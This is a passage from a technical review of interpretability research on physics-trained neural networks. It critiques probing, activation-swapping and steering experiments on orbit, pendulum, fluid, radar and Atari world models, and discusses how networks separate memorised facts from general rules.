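The fluid results also weaken the paper's claim that physics becomes readable whenever a network predicts well. In simulations of a red supergiant star, the probe's energy readings were off by 92.5% on a network with a prediction error of 0.04, but by only 25.6% on one with a prediction error of 0.09. The bound sets only an upper limit on the probe's error, so it does not imply, as the paper assumes, that the probe must fail on a network that predicts poorly.

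For the best supergiant network, symbolic regression returned

E ≈ 1.45·P + 0.42·ρ·v²

where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the gas's speed towards or away from the star's centre. The paper accepts the second term as a correction for moving gas because its units are right. But the probe's target was internal energy, which by definition excludes the energy of bulk motion. The probe may have picked up a mixture of the two kinds of energy because they rise and fall together in these simulations.

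### The trouble with 7,000 bins

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the original failure. A transformer represents each bin by its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random. Nothing in the input indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, just as nothing in the input to the nuclear networks described earlier indicated that 51 comes after 50. So the orbit network has to learn the layout of space from the data.

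Liu and colleagues tested how well the trained network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned the bins' positions. A linear probe recovered the positions from the bins' embeddings with an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds of points, one for each quarter of the circle.

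They then studied how such a map forms by training small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. With D training tokens and V bins, the map's shortfall followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Making embeddings longer than about eight numbers per bin didn't help. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed considerably, while cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. Fewer bins make predictions coarser, so the best number is a compromise between a better map and finer predictions.

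Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal-breaker, since a network can't compute gravity without distances. This seems too strong, because embeddings are only the network's input and later layers can reorganize poorly encoded information. In the PhyIP experiments, a small neural network recovered force from the early layers better than a linear probe did, and the linear probe improved with depth until the tenth block of layers. One would expect this pattern if the orbit-trained network gradually computed positions that its embeddings encode badly.

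The bins also obscure gravity's effect from one week to the next. If the Earth repeated last week's movement exactly, it would miss its true position by about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin (0.0143 AU), because gravity bends its path. For Jupiter the difference is only about a 27th of a bin, so a few weekly positions contain almost no information about the force on it. A network given these positions has to use a much longer stretch of the orbit, which favours Kepler's approach over Newton's.

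The alternative is to give the network exact coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that the likely reason is that small errors accumulate when the network takes its own predictions as input, and simulated planets soon fall into the star or fly away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle imperfect inputs. With well-chosen settings for both methods, exact coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

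### Two past positions or a hundred

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates and simpler data: one planet, one fixed star and 100 equally spaced positions per orbit. They varied the context length, which is the number of past positions available to the network for each prediction. They then used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity. One was the force, including its strength and direction. The other was the shape of the ellipse, described by its two half-axes and by the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis towards the planet's closest approach. The table gives the best R² from any layer:

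| Quantity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Between these extremes, the force became steadily harder to read from the layers and the ellipse easier as the context grew. Networks with longer contexts also predicted more accurately. In this experiment, then, the better predictor encoded force less precisely, and the quantities it encoded best were case parameters rather than a law.

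The score of 0.999 is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let r₋, r₀ and r₊ be a planet's previous, current and next positions. Over a short time step Δt, its acceleration is approximately

(r₊ − 2r₀ + r₋) / Δt²

Acceleration is a linear function of the two past positions and the next one. If a layer contains all three, with the next one as predicted, in a linearly readable form, a linear probe can compute the acceleration, and therefore the force, however the network arrived at its prediction. A network given only two positions must keep both and produce the third, so some layer is likely to allow this calculation. The result shows that the network computes something equivalent to the force, because it couldn't predict accurately from two positions otherwise, but not that it represents force as a separate quantity or uses it in an intermediate step.

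The simplified data also made Newton's law easier to learn. At a given distance, the star's pull was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the network never had to learn the role of mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varies between systems. A planet can pass through the same two points under a stronger or weaker pull, so a network would need at least a third position to infer the star's mass and predict where the planet goes next.

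In a blog post on the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu says that the network of Vafa and colleagues learned Kepler's laws. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from different networks, which Liu and colleagues trained on exact coordinates. They tested the original network only for its map of positions. The claim also fits poorly with the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, which says that spatial smoothness is "required for any world model to be learned". If so, a network without a good map should not have learned Kepler's model either.

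### Comparing the evidence

The groups apply different standards to similar scores. PhyIP's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and *The Observer Effect in World Models* counts it as recovering the physics. Liu and colleagues obtained a higher R² for force, about 0.9, from their network with 100 past positions, but describe the network as only partly capturing the force. PhyIP's test was harder, since its score comes from cases outside the training range. But neither paper gives the score that a network that only continues ellipses should get, which makes it difficult to judge whether 0.83 or 0.9 is high.

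None of the three studies reports a force probe on an untrained orbit network. This control is especially important for Liu and colleagues because the force in their data depends only on the current position, which the network receives as input, so a probe might recover some of the force even from a network with random weights. PhyIP's comparison with the raw input is useful, but it would be stronger if the linear probe received three successive exact positions, from which it could calculate the acceleration using the formula above.

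The disagreement is also smaller than it appears in the papers, because their tests measure different things. A probe on a frozen layer tests whether the network stores a quantity in readable form, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on that quantity when it learns something new. Both results could be correct, since force might be partly readable from the layers even if the network learns some other pattern when fine-tuned on a few examples. Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to either critique, but they anticipated this point in their original paper, noting that many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same layer and that a standard probe can't show which one the network uses.

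The original orbit network probably encodes positions well in its later layers, along with enough information about the orbit to partly recover the force. No one has shown that it encodes Newton's law. The failed fine-tuning doesn't prove that the law is absent, because the solar-system test used very few labels and the forces in the larger test varied widely. The failure on pairs of bodies with comparable masses is harder to dismiss, because the positions in those cases contained the information the network needed.

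More varied training data would make the two rules easier to tell apart. Liu points out that continuing a curve works for a single planet but fails for chaotic motion, whereas Newton's mechanics covers both. Three bodies of similar mass that pull on one another generally don't follow ellipses, so a network could not predict their motion by Kepler's rule.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, provide some evidence that fine-tuning can still be informative. They trained several versions of an orbit transformer with 7,000 bins, some with extra training signals, including one that encouraged each body's representation to change predictably over time. They then added a new linear output for force to each version and updated all its weights 1,000 times, using 25 labelled points per orbit. In some comparisons, the signal for predictable change improved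 force learning, including predictions of the force's direction after a change in the star's mass. These differences in earlier training should have had little effect if full fine-tuning simply erased what a network had learned. They also found that a better reading of a physical quantity did not necessarily improve long-range forecasts, so it is worth testing whether a network uses the quantities that a probe can read.

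## Changing a layer to see whether the network uses what it holds

To test whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can read, researchers change the quantity's value while the network runs.

### Swapping a value between two cases

Liao and Cao use a standard method, activation interchange, which starts from a fitted linear probe. The probe's weights w define a direction in the layer, û = w/|w|. Moving the activations along û changes the probe's reading, while moving them at right angles to û leaves it alone. The researcher picks two states, a target s and a donor s′, and then takes four steps:

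1. Run the network on both states and record the layer's activations, h(s) and h(s′).
2. Run the network on the target again, but give the activations the donor's value along û:

   h_new = h(s) + (û · h(s′) − û · h(s)) û

3. Let the remaining layers compute the output, and record how far it moved, Δg.
4. Record the true difference in the quantity between donor and target, Δφ.

After many such pairs, the researcher calculates the correlation between Δg and Δφ, which Liao and Cao call the transfer correlation.

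Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (3, 1) for the target and (5, 4) for the donor, and û is (0.6, 0.8). The target's value along û is 2.6 and the donor's is 6.2. The edit adds the difference, 3.6, times û to the target, which gives (5.16, 3.88). The probe now returns the donor's reading, although the edited activations match neither state.

Any edit might disturb the output, so Liao and Cao repeat the procedure with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled labels. Both controls should give a transfer correlation near zero. Liao and Cao also have the network predict only one step ahead, because errors that build up over many steps would be hard to separate from the effect of the edit.

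### Energy in small networks and in Poseidon-B

In the pendulum network described earlier, swapping the energy reading gave a transfer correlation close to zero for the predicted next state. Liao and Cao then kept the layer frozen and trained a new output stage, or head, to predict the pendulum's largest angle. For a frictionless pendulum of fixed length, that angle depends only on the energy. With the new head, the same swap in the same layer gave a transfer correlation of +0.97.

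They found a similar contrast in other simulated systems and in Poseidon-B, a foundation model with 158 million weights that other researchers had trained on fluids and related systems:

| System | Quantity | Probe's R² | Transfer correlation, next state | Transfer correlation, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit (coil and capacitor) | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
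| Particle under a central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave on a 32-point grid | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Planetary orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective decides whether a network uses a conserved quantity. The wave result doesn't support this in the way the table suggests, because the R² of 0.99 comes from a network trained on energy. In the network trained to predict the wave's next state, a probe read energy with an R² of only 0.13, so it is hard to say that this network holds energy in readable form but doesn't use it.

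### What these correlations can show

The high correlations in the last column are partly automatic. Suppose the new head were linear and had the same weights as the probe. It would output w · h(s) + b before the swap and w · h(s′) + b after it, which is also its output for the donor. If the head predicts energy well, Δg is then almost equal to Δφ and the transfer correlation is close to 1, even if the rest of the network never uses energy. Liao and Cao's heads may be more complicated than this, but any head trained to output energy has to get it from the layer. Its success therefore shows that the swap can work, but not that the original network ever used energy.

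The swap doesn't always work, even with such a head. The circuit's transfer correlation was only 0.31, although Liao and Cao report that their heads predicted their targets with an R² of at least 0.99. A more conservative analysis of the pendulum gave 0.17 instead of 0.97. When they varied the size of the pendulum network's layer, the head's transfer correlation was 0.70 with 16 units and 0.19 with 64, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. They attribute the drop to larger layers carrying more spare copies of the energy, which the swap misses. If so, a network could depend entirely on energy and still have a transfer correlation near 0.2. For the next-state prediction, they found no effect even when they swapped 5 and 16 directions at once, which makes spare copies a less likely explanation there.

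The measure itself has a more serious problem. Liao and Cao describe the next-state output as a single coordinate of the prediction, which for a pendulum would be its next angle or next velocity. If we copied the donor's entire layer into the target's run, the network would predict the donor's next state, so the edit would have transferred everything the network could use. But a high-energy pendulum moves left as often as right, so across many pairs, neither the changes in velocity nor the changes in angle would correlate with the changes in energy. If even copying the whole layer gives a transfer correlation of zero, a zero for the energy direction alone is weak evidence that the network doesn't use energy.

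This would also explain why the result depends on the kind of quantity. Near the output of Poseidon-B, the fluid's total horizontal velocity had a transfer correlation of 0.36 with the prediction, while its kinetic energy had one of −0.04. Total velocity is the sum of the velocities that the network predicts, so its changes don't cancel, whereas kinetic energy depends on the squares of those velocities. Liao and Cao recognise the pattern, and say that the next-state result measures how much a quantity overlaps with the output's coordinates, not whether it is useful. It would be better to measure the energy of the predicted state, which is ½ω² − g cos θ for a pendulum of length 1. Copying the whole layer would then give a correlation close to 1, and a correlation of zero for the energy direction would suggest that the network doesn't use it.

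Even so, the pendulum network probably has no need for energy. Its input is the current angle and velocity, and Newton's mechanics gives the angular acceleration as

−(g/L) sin θ

The angle, the velocity and this formula are enough to compute the next state, so a network that had learned the law perfectly could ignore energy. Testing whether it uses sin θ would be more informative, because the law requires that quantity.

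Liao and Cao also report that their measure predicts accuracy outside the training conditions. They tested twelve networks on a task with a shortcut, a cue that works in the training data and fails elsewhere. A probe read the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. They subtracted the transfer correlation for next-state prediction from the one for the relevant objective. Six networks had a difference of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14 on the new data. The other six had a difference of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Across all twelve, the correlation between difference and accuracy was 0.97. But the networks form two tight clusters, so almost anything that differs between the clusters would produce a correlation that high. The measure separated good networks from bad ones where the probe could not, but these data don't show whether it would rank networks that fall in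 between.

Research outside physics gives cleaner evidence that networks can hold readable quantities without relying on them. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes and abstract visual puzzles. Linear probes could read many task variables from the networks' activations. Removing the probes' directions affected performance about as little as removing random directions, while interventions on the whole state had much larger effects. Task performance has no sign, so effects could not cancel as they could with the pendulum. The networks may still use some of these variables, though, if they hold spare copies that the removal missed.

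### Following the Doppler relation through a network

Chen and colleagues avoid the need for a probe's direction by changing the physical situation and tracing the effect through their radar network. To change the walker's speed towards or away from the radar, they split each marker's movement between two frames into a part along the line to the radar and a sideways part. They then rebuilt the walk frame by frame:

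new position = previous new position + α · (movement along the line) + (sideways movement)

With α at 0.5, the walker approaches the radar at half the speed but moves sideways as before. A negative α reverses the approach.

If the network follows the Doppler relation, multiplying the speed by α should multiply the average frequency of its output by α. Let m(α) be the factor by which the network's output actually changes, and m*(α) the factor that the Doppler relation gives. The consistency score is

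M = 1 − Σ(m(α) − m*(α))² / Σ(m*(α) − m̄*)²

where the sums run over the tested values of α and m̄* is the average of m*(α). This has the same form as R². The whole network scored 0.988 over the range that the radar can measure, from α = −1.16 to α = 1.16. As described earlier, the agreement weakened outside that range.

Chen and colleagues also removed all movement along the line and scaled only the sideways movement, which causes almost no Doppler shift. The network's output barely changed. Changing the walker's speed also changes where the walker ends up, so if the network were reacting to unusual positions, scaling the sideways movement should have changed its output noticeably.

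They then looked for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for this behaviour. They could swap 18 components, mostly attention heads, which combine information from different markers or different moments. They ran the network on the original walk but replaced the chosen components' activations with those from the altered walk. If those components carry the response to speed, the output should change as it does when the whole network receives the altered walk. Nine components were enough for a score of about 0.90, or 91% of the full network's. Seven of the nine belong to the stage that compares moments in time. A circuit of only three components scored about 0.50.

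When the other nine components received the altered activations instead, the score was about −2.5. A network that ignored the change in speed would keep m(α) at 1 for every α and score about −2.2 if the values of α were evenly spaced. These nine components therefore contributed almost nothing to the Doppler response, yet a linear probe partly recovered the walker's speed from them, with an R² of 0.35.

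Chen and colleagues tested whether the nine-component circuit needed activations from the matching altered walk by replacing them with activations from unrelated moments. The score fell from 0.90 to about −2.1. The same replacement in the other nine components gave about −2.2, close to the −2.5 produced by activations from the matching walk. The evidence that the circuit is sufficient is therefore more specific than the evidence that it is necessary.

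Chen and colleagues also separated each attention head's choice of which moments to combine from the information it supplies from those moments. Transferring only the choices from the altered walk recovered much more of the Doppler response than transferring only the information. In the smallest circuit, one head attends mostly to early frames in the recording window and another to late ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network estimates speed by comparing positions at different times, with shorter gaps for faster movement. This fits the results, but they didn't test the choice of gap directly.

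Swapping whole components shows which ones carry the network's response to speed, but each may carry other information too. The study also reduces each radar signal to its average frequency, so it provides little evidence about the finer patterns that moving arms and legs produce.

### Steering fluids and games

Some researchers push activations in a chosen direction instead of swapping values between cases, and watch what the network generates. Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, did this with Walrus, the fluid model described earlier. They compared Walrus's activations for contrasting physical conditions and took the difference as a direction. In its simplest form, the method is

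d = average activations with vortices − average activations without vortices

h_new = h + α · d

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. Fear and colleagues found directions for vortices, for diffusion and for the passage of time. Adding these directions while Walrus ran could create or remove vortices, strengthen or weaken diffusion, and speed up or slow down a simulation.

Directions taken from one physical system also worked in others. This is good evidence against a purely sample-specific explanation, because there is no obvious reason a direction that encoded a quirk of one dataset would create vortices in another. It is weaker evidence that Walrus encodes the physical concepts themselves, because a direction computed from the difference between two sets of simulations can reflect any way the sets differ. Flows with vortices may also be faster and have more fine detail, and the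 later frames of many simulations look more mixed than the early ones. A direction for "more fine detail" or "more mixed" could transfer between systems too. A stricter test would measure whether an added vortex then moves as the fluid equations require. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's sparse features gave a less clear picture of Walrus.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. Linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND. They predicted the paddle's position almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels.

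Zhang then pushed one layer of IRIS along the probes' directions while it simulated Breakout, and measured how much its predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The strength of the push and the KL divergence had a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle's position. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses all three.

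A correlation of 0.97 is what almost any direction would give. KL divergence can't be negative and is zero when there is no push, so for small pushes it grows roughly with the square of the strength. If the strengths are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between the strength and its square is

√(15/16) ≈ 0.97

Any direction that affects the output smoothly should therefore score about this high, even if it has nothing to do with the ball. Zhang reports no results for a random direction to compare against. The experiment also measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. Zhang did not run it on DIAMOND. Pushes along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of pushes along the ball's, which is more informative because it at least shows that the directions differ.

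### Why a successful push can mislead

Even if pushing the activations along a direction moved the ball exactly where the researcher wanted, the network might not use that direction to place the ball when it runs unedited. One reason is that edits create activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce such activations, for almost any shape that the natural activations form.

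Copying part of one activation into another can shift a layer to a state outside the training data. Suppose a layer holds a pendulum's angle θ and velocity ω, and the small-swing energy from before, ½(θ² + ω²), never exceeds ½ in the training data. One pendulum is at the end of its swing, with θ = 1 and ω = 0, and another is passing through the bottom, with θ = 0 and ω = 1. Copying the first pendulum's angle into the second gives θ = 1 and ω = 1. Each value occurs in the data, but together they give an energy of 1, twice the highest in the data. Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in language models under three common methods, one of which moves activations along a difference between averages.

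These shifts can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the unusual part. They can also activate a part of the network that is normally silent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₃. Changing h₁ does nothing, and h₂ is always zero. With an input of 3 and a donor of 5, swapping the value along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally changes the activations from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2h₂ + h₃ = 2 · 1 + 3 = 5. This matches the donor's output because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs makes h₂ nonzero, although neither h₁ nor h₂ plays any part in the network's normal operation. If h₁ held a pendulum's energy, the swap would make the energy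 look essential even though the network doesn't use it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences where it must choose between two names. Swapping activations along one direction in a layer cut the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. Replacing all of that layer's activations had almost no effect, and if anything strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output ignores, the swap cut the preference by only 13.5%. The same check barely weakened the effect of a direction in the model's main stream of information, which they had independent evidence that the model used. Researchers who steer physics models could run this check on directions in similar layers.

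Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also include sensible explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives the objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its hidden coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They argue that such a rotation is much less natural in a real model, where it would have to mix separate components.

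Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test sentence and switched on only when an edit pushed activations outside their usual range. Turning the pathways off showed which successful edits had depended on them. In models with easily detectable pathways, an automatic search looked for directions to edit on a task about gendered pronouns, and 81–100% of its successful edits worked mainly through the planted pathways. A search that selects edits for producing the right output can therefore favour edits that work through a mechanism the model doesn't use on normal text.

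Checking whether the edited activations looked normal didn't help identify misleading successes. On the pronoun task, edits that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful edits. Liu and Chen had more success checking later layers. They reran each edit while limiting the units in those layers to the values seen in normal runs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified most misleading successes when individual units had left their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

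In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on abnormal activity in single units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, for edits deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to carry the information. The problem seems rare in some models and common in others, at least for edits of this kind. A physics model could have it too, so it has to be checked, and Zhang reports no such check for IRIS.

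### An edit that has to produce a whole future

A more demanding test is to specify in advance how the whole future should change. Liu and Chen (2026), a different pair of researchers with the same surnames, did this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They used a network that simulates two colliding discs and stores its current state in 192 activations. They recorded how these activations changed when the network observed a disc whose velocity had suddenly changed, and found the four directions that captured most of the change across 1,024 cases. They then fitted a linear formula that uses the discs' current state and the desired change in velocity to calculate how far to push the activations along each direction.

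In each test, the researchers pushed the activations once and let the network run for 12 steps with no further input. They compared the result with a simulation in which the disc's velocity had really changed. They fixed the procedure on one set of networks, then trained three new ones to test it. Two of the three met all the criteria, for discs that never touched and for discs that collided. The third succeeded with collisions but met the criteria in only 71% of the cases without contact. Random pushes of the same size failed in all three networks, and pushes meant for the other disc didn't produce the intended future.

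This is much stronger evidence of use than a growing KL divergence, because the network had to turn one edit into the correct sequence of later positions and velocities. The edit also imitates a change the network makes when it encounters a new velocity, so the edit is less likely to work through a pathway that is normally inactive. But the training data included trajectories with sudden velocity changes like this one, which may have made the network unusually easy to edit in this way.

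Liu and Chen also tried this method on a disc's position, but the intended edits didn't stand out clearly enough from the control edits. The velocity experiment supports the claim that the network uses something equivalent to each disc's velocity. But velocity is a state variable, not a law, so the experiment doesn't show what rule the network applies when the discs collide.

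## Training on a rule mixed with arbitrary facts

An experimenter can measure memorisation and generalisation separately in one network by including training examples that no rule predicts. For example, they could simulate 10,000 pendulums and give 2,000 of them periods picked at random from those of the other 8,000. The network can reproduce the 2,000 random periods only by memorising them. To predict the period of a new pendulum, it has to use a pattern in the other 8,000, though it may be interpolating between them rather than applying the square-root law.

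### Random labels

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took this design to its extreme in 2017 by training networks on images with entirely random labels. The networks fitted these labels perfectly, without much more training than real labels required. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, then asked whether networks treat real data the same way. They trained a network 100 times from different random starts, each time for a single pass through the data. The network classified some real images correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run, which makes sense if the easy ones fit a pattern that networks learn early. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce.

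Arpit and colleagues also gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on clean images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as the network fitted the random labels, so it had learned general patterns first and memorised later. Dropout limited how well networks fitted random labels but barely changed their accuracy on real images, so the amount of memorisation depends on the training method as well as the data. Arpit and colleagues define memorisation as what networks do when trained on noise. Their results show that networks don't rely on brute-force memorisation for real data, but a network could still memorise some real examples while learning the patterns.

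### Watching an algorithm replace memorised answers

In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues found a way to follow both kinds of content through training. Their network learned modular addition. Given two numbers a and b, it had to return the remainder of a + b after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and planted no false answers, but the network could still memorise those pairs instead of learning to add.

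The trained network turned out to represent each number as a position on several circles. For a few whole numbers k, it computed the sine and cosine of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113, and combined them with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gave each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of the terms cos(w(a + b − c)), with one term for each k. Every term is largest when c is the right answer, and going once round the clock doesn't change any term because the cosine repeats.

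Knowing these key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could split the network's output in two. For the restricted loss, they kept only the part of the output at the key frequencies and measured the prediction error. This error is low if the general algorithm works on its own. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies, kept everything else and measured the error on the training pairs. That error is low if the network can answer those pairs without the algorithm, which means from memory. The two measures showed three stages:

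| Stage | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network memorises | falls | high | high | falls |
| The algorithm forms | low | high | falls | rises |
| Memorised answers fade | low | drops sharply | falls further | high |

In the middle stage, the general algorithm was already developing inside the network, but the ordinary losses hardly moved. The network still got new pairs wrong because the memorised part of its output interfered with the algorithm's part. Someone who tested only its accuracy would therefore have concluded that it was only memorising.

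The method requires the researcher to have already worked out the trained network's algorithm. In a physics network, the researcher is usually still trying to find the directions that encode the law.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

Arpit and colleagues noticed that networks trained on partly noisy handwritten digits needed more units to reach their best accuracy on clean digits. They suggested that a larger network can fit the noise without disrupting its fit to the real pattern. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out when this is possible in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically.

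Each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule,

y = sign(w · x)

where w is a fixed list of weights that the learner never sees. With probability ε, a coin flip decides the label, which makes it a "fact". The learner isn't told which labels are facts, but the experimenter keeps a record and tracks two errors:

- The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training set that the trained learner gets wrong.
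- The generalisation error is the share of new inputs for which it gets the rule's label wrong.

A model that has learned only the rule has a memorisation error of 50%, because half the coin flips match the rule by chance. A model that has stored the facts and guesses on all other inputs has a generalisation error of 50%.

A purely linear learner can't make both errors low. Farné and colleagues compared it with kernel methods, which predict a label for a new input from its similarity to every training input. Their theory covers a broad class of similarity functions, and a simple representative is

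K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs. An input has an overlap of about 1 with itself. With 10,000 numbers per input, two different inputs typically overlap by only about 0.01, which makes ρ² about 0.0001. The second term is therefore almost zero between different inputs and at full strength between an input and itself. It can store one example's label with almost no effect on any other prediction, while the first term gathers the faint overlaps that reveal the rule.

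Training can also include a penalty λ on large weights, which helps the learner ignore the coin flips. For learners that minimise squared error, the rule comes out best when

λ + b = a · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

provided that λ isn't negative. Only the sum matters for the rule, but the two parts affect the facts differently, because a penalty makes the learner forget some of them while b stores them. If 10% of the labels are facts, the right-hand side is 0.94a. A kernel with b = 0.94a needs no penalty, so it recalls every fact and still reaches the lowest generalisation error of any kernel in the class. With about 2.2 training examples per input number, that error is 20.8%, close to the 20.1% that is the best any method could achieve. The gap widens with more data. Quadrupling a large training set would halve the kernel's error, whereas the best possible error would fall to a quarter.

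### One layer that holds both

A kernel's similarity function is fixed before training, whereas a neural network learns its own representation. Farné and colleagues therefore ran an image version of the experiment with neural networks. Of the 6,144 training images, 1,228 were photographs of cars with random labels, which served as the facts, and the rest were photographs of cats and dogs, which served as the rule. They trained each network once, froze it, removed its output stage and fitted a new linear output to the last remaining layer for each of many penalties.

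On an untrained two-layer network, the output with the lowest error on new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the cars' labels wrong. Training the two-layer network reduced both errors but didn't remove the conflict between them. On a trained four-layer network, the output with the lowest test error still reproduced all 1,228 random labels.

Training must have arranged the cars in the four-layer network's last layer according to their arbitrary labels, in the same 432 activations that separate cats from dogs. The new output was fitted to the cars' labels too, but it could not have memorised them without this arrangement. A linear output can typically fit about twice as many random labels as it has inputs, or about 860 here, and the new output failed to fit the random labels on an untrained copy of the network.

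The image experiment sets an easier task than the mathematical model because all the facts are cars and all the rule's examples are animals. The network can distinguish the two from the picture and could handle them separately. In the mathematical model, nothing about an input shows whether its label is a fact. A pendulum experiment that assigned false periods to some otherwise ordinary pendulums would be closer to the mathematical model. The image results also come from a single set of photographs. Farné and colleagues trained each network from five random starts and selected the best penalty using the test images.

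### True structure under false labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for general content in networks that appear to have memorised almost everything. They studied eight combinations of network and image dataset, redrawing a share of the labels at random before training. With ten classes, redrawing 80% of the labels makes about 72% of them wrong, because one random draw in ten returns the true label on average.

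For each class, their probe finds the directions in a layer that the activations of training images with that label occupy. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's activations. Although they fitted the probe to the same corrupted labels as the network, it predicted the true labels of new images more accurately than the network in 31 of 32 comparisons, using the best layer in each. One network, trained on small pictures of clothing with 80% of the labels redrawn, classified 25.6% of new pictures correctly, while the probe classified about 74% correctly.

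A calculation suggests why the same labels can give such different results. Of the pictures labelled "coat", 28% really are coats and each of the other nine classes contributes 8%, so the coats have the most influence on a probe that summarises the whole group. The network, however, has fitted every wrong label individually, which distorts its output for similar new pictures.

Much of the gain may therefore come from the probe and the pictures themselves. Ketha and Ramaswamy checked this by applying the probe to untrained networks, where it still usually beat the trained network's own output, except when few labels were wrong. For handwritten digits with 80% of the labels redrawn, the probe raised accuracy from 32.1% to 83.4%, but it did no better on trained layers than on untrained ones. In the clothing network and most others, it did do better on trained layers. When they fitted the probe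 to the true labels instead, at least one trained layer beat the untrained layers in every network. Training on mostly false labels can therefore improve a layer's encoding of the true classes, but the raw gains of about 50 points greatly overstate the effect.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks on true labels and then fitting the probe to shuffled labels that the networks had not been trained on. In a dataset of 100 kinds of object with 80% of the labels redrawn, a perfect classifier would match only about 21% of the labels, but the probe matched nearly all of them. The layers had never stored these labels, so the probe itself had memorised them, as in the control tasks described earlier. On handwritten digits, the probe matched hardly more of the shuffled labels than the network did.

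### How much an output owes to memory

A layer can encode both physics and details of its training data, so finding one doesn't rule out the other. A layer from which a probe can read a pendulum's energy may also hold stored examples, and the law may still be encoded in a layer from which a probe can identify every training simulation. Erasing the identifying information doesn't separate the two, because it also removes quantities that stay constant within a simulation. It is more useful to ask how much a given output depends on each.

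For continuous quantities, planted facts can provide a number. Suppose the experimenter adds a random offset δ to a pendulum's true period T, and the trained network predicts T̂ for that pendulum. The share of the offset that the network reproduces is

s = (T̂ − T) / δ

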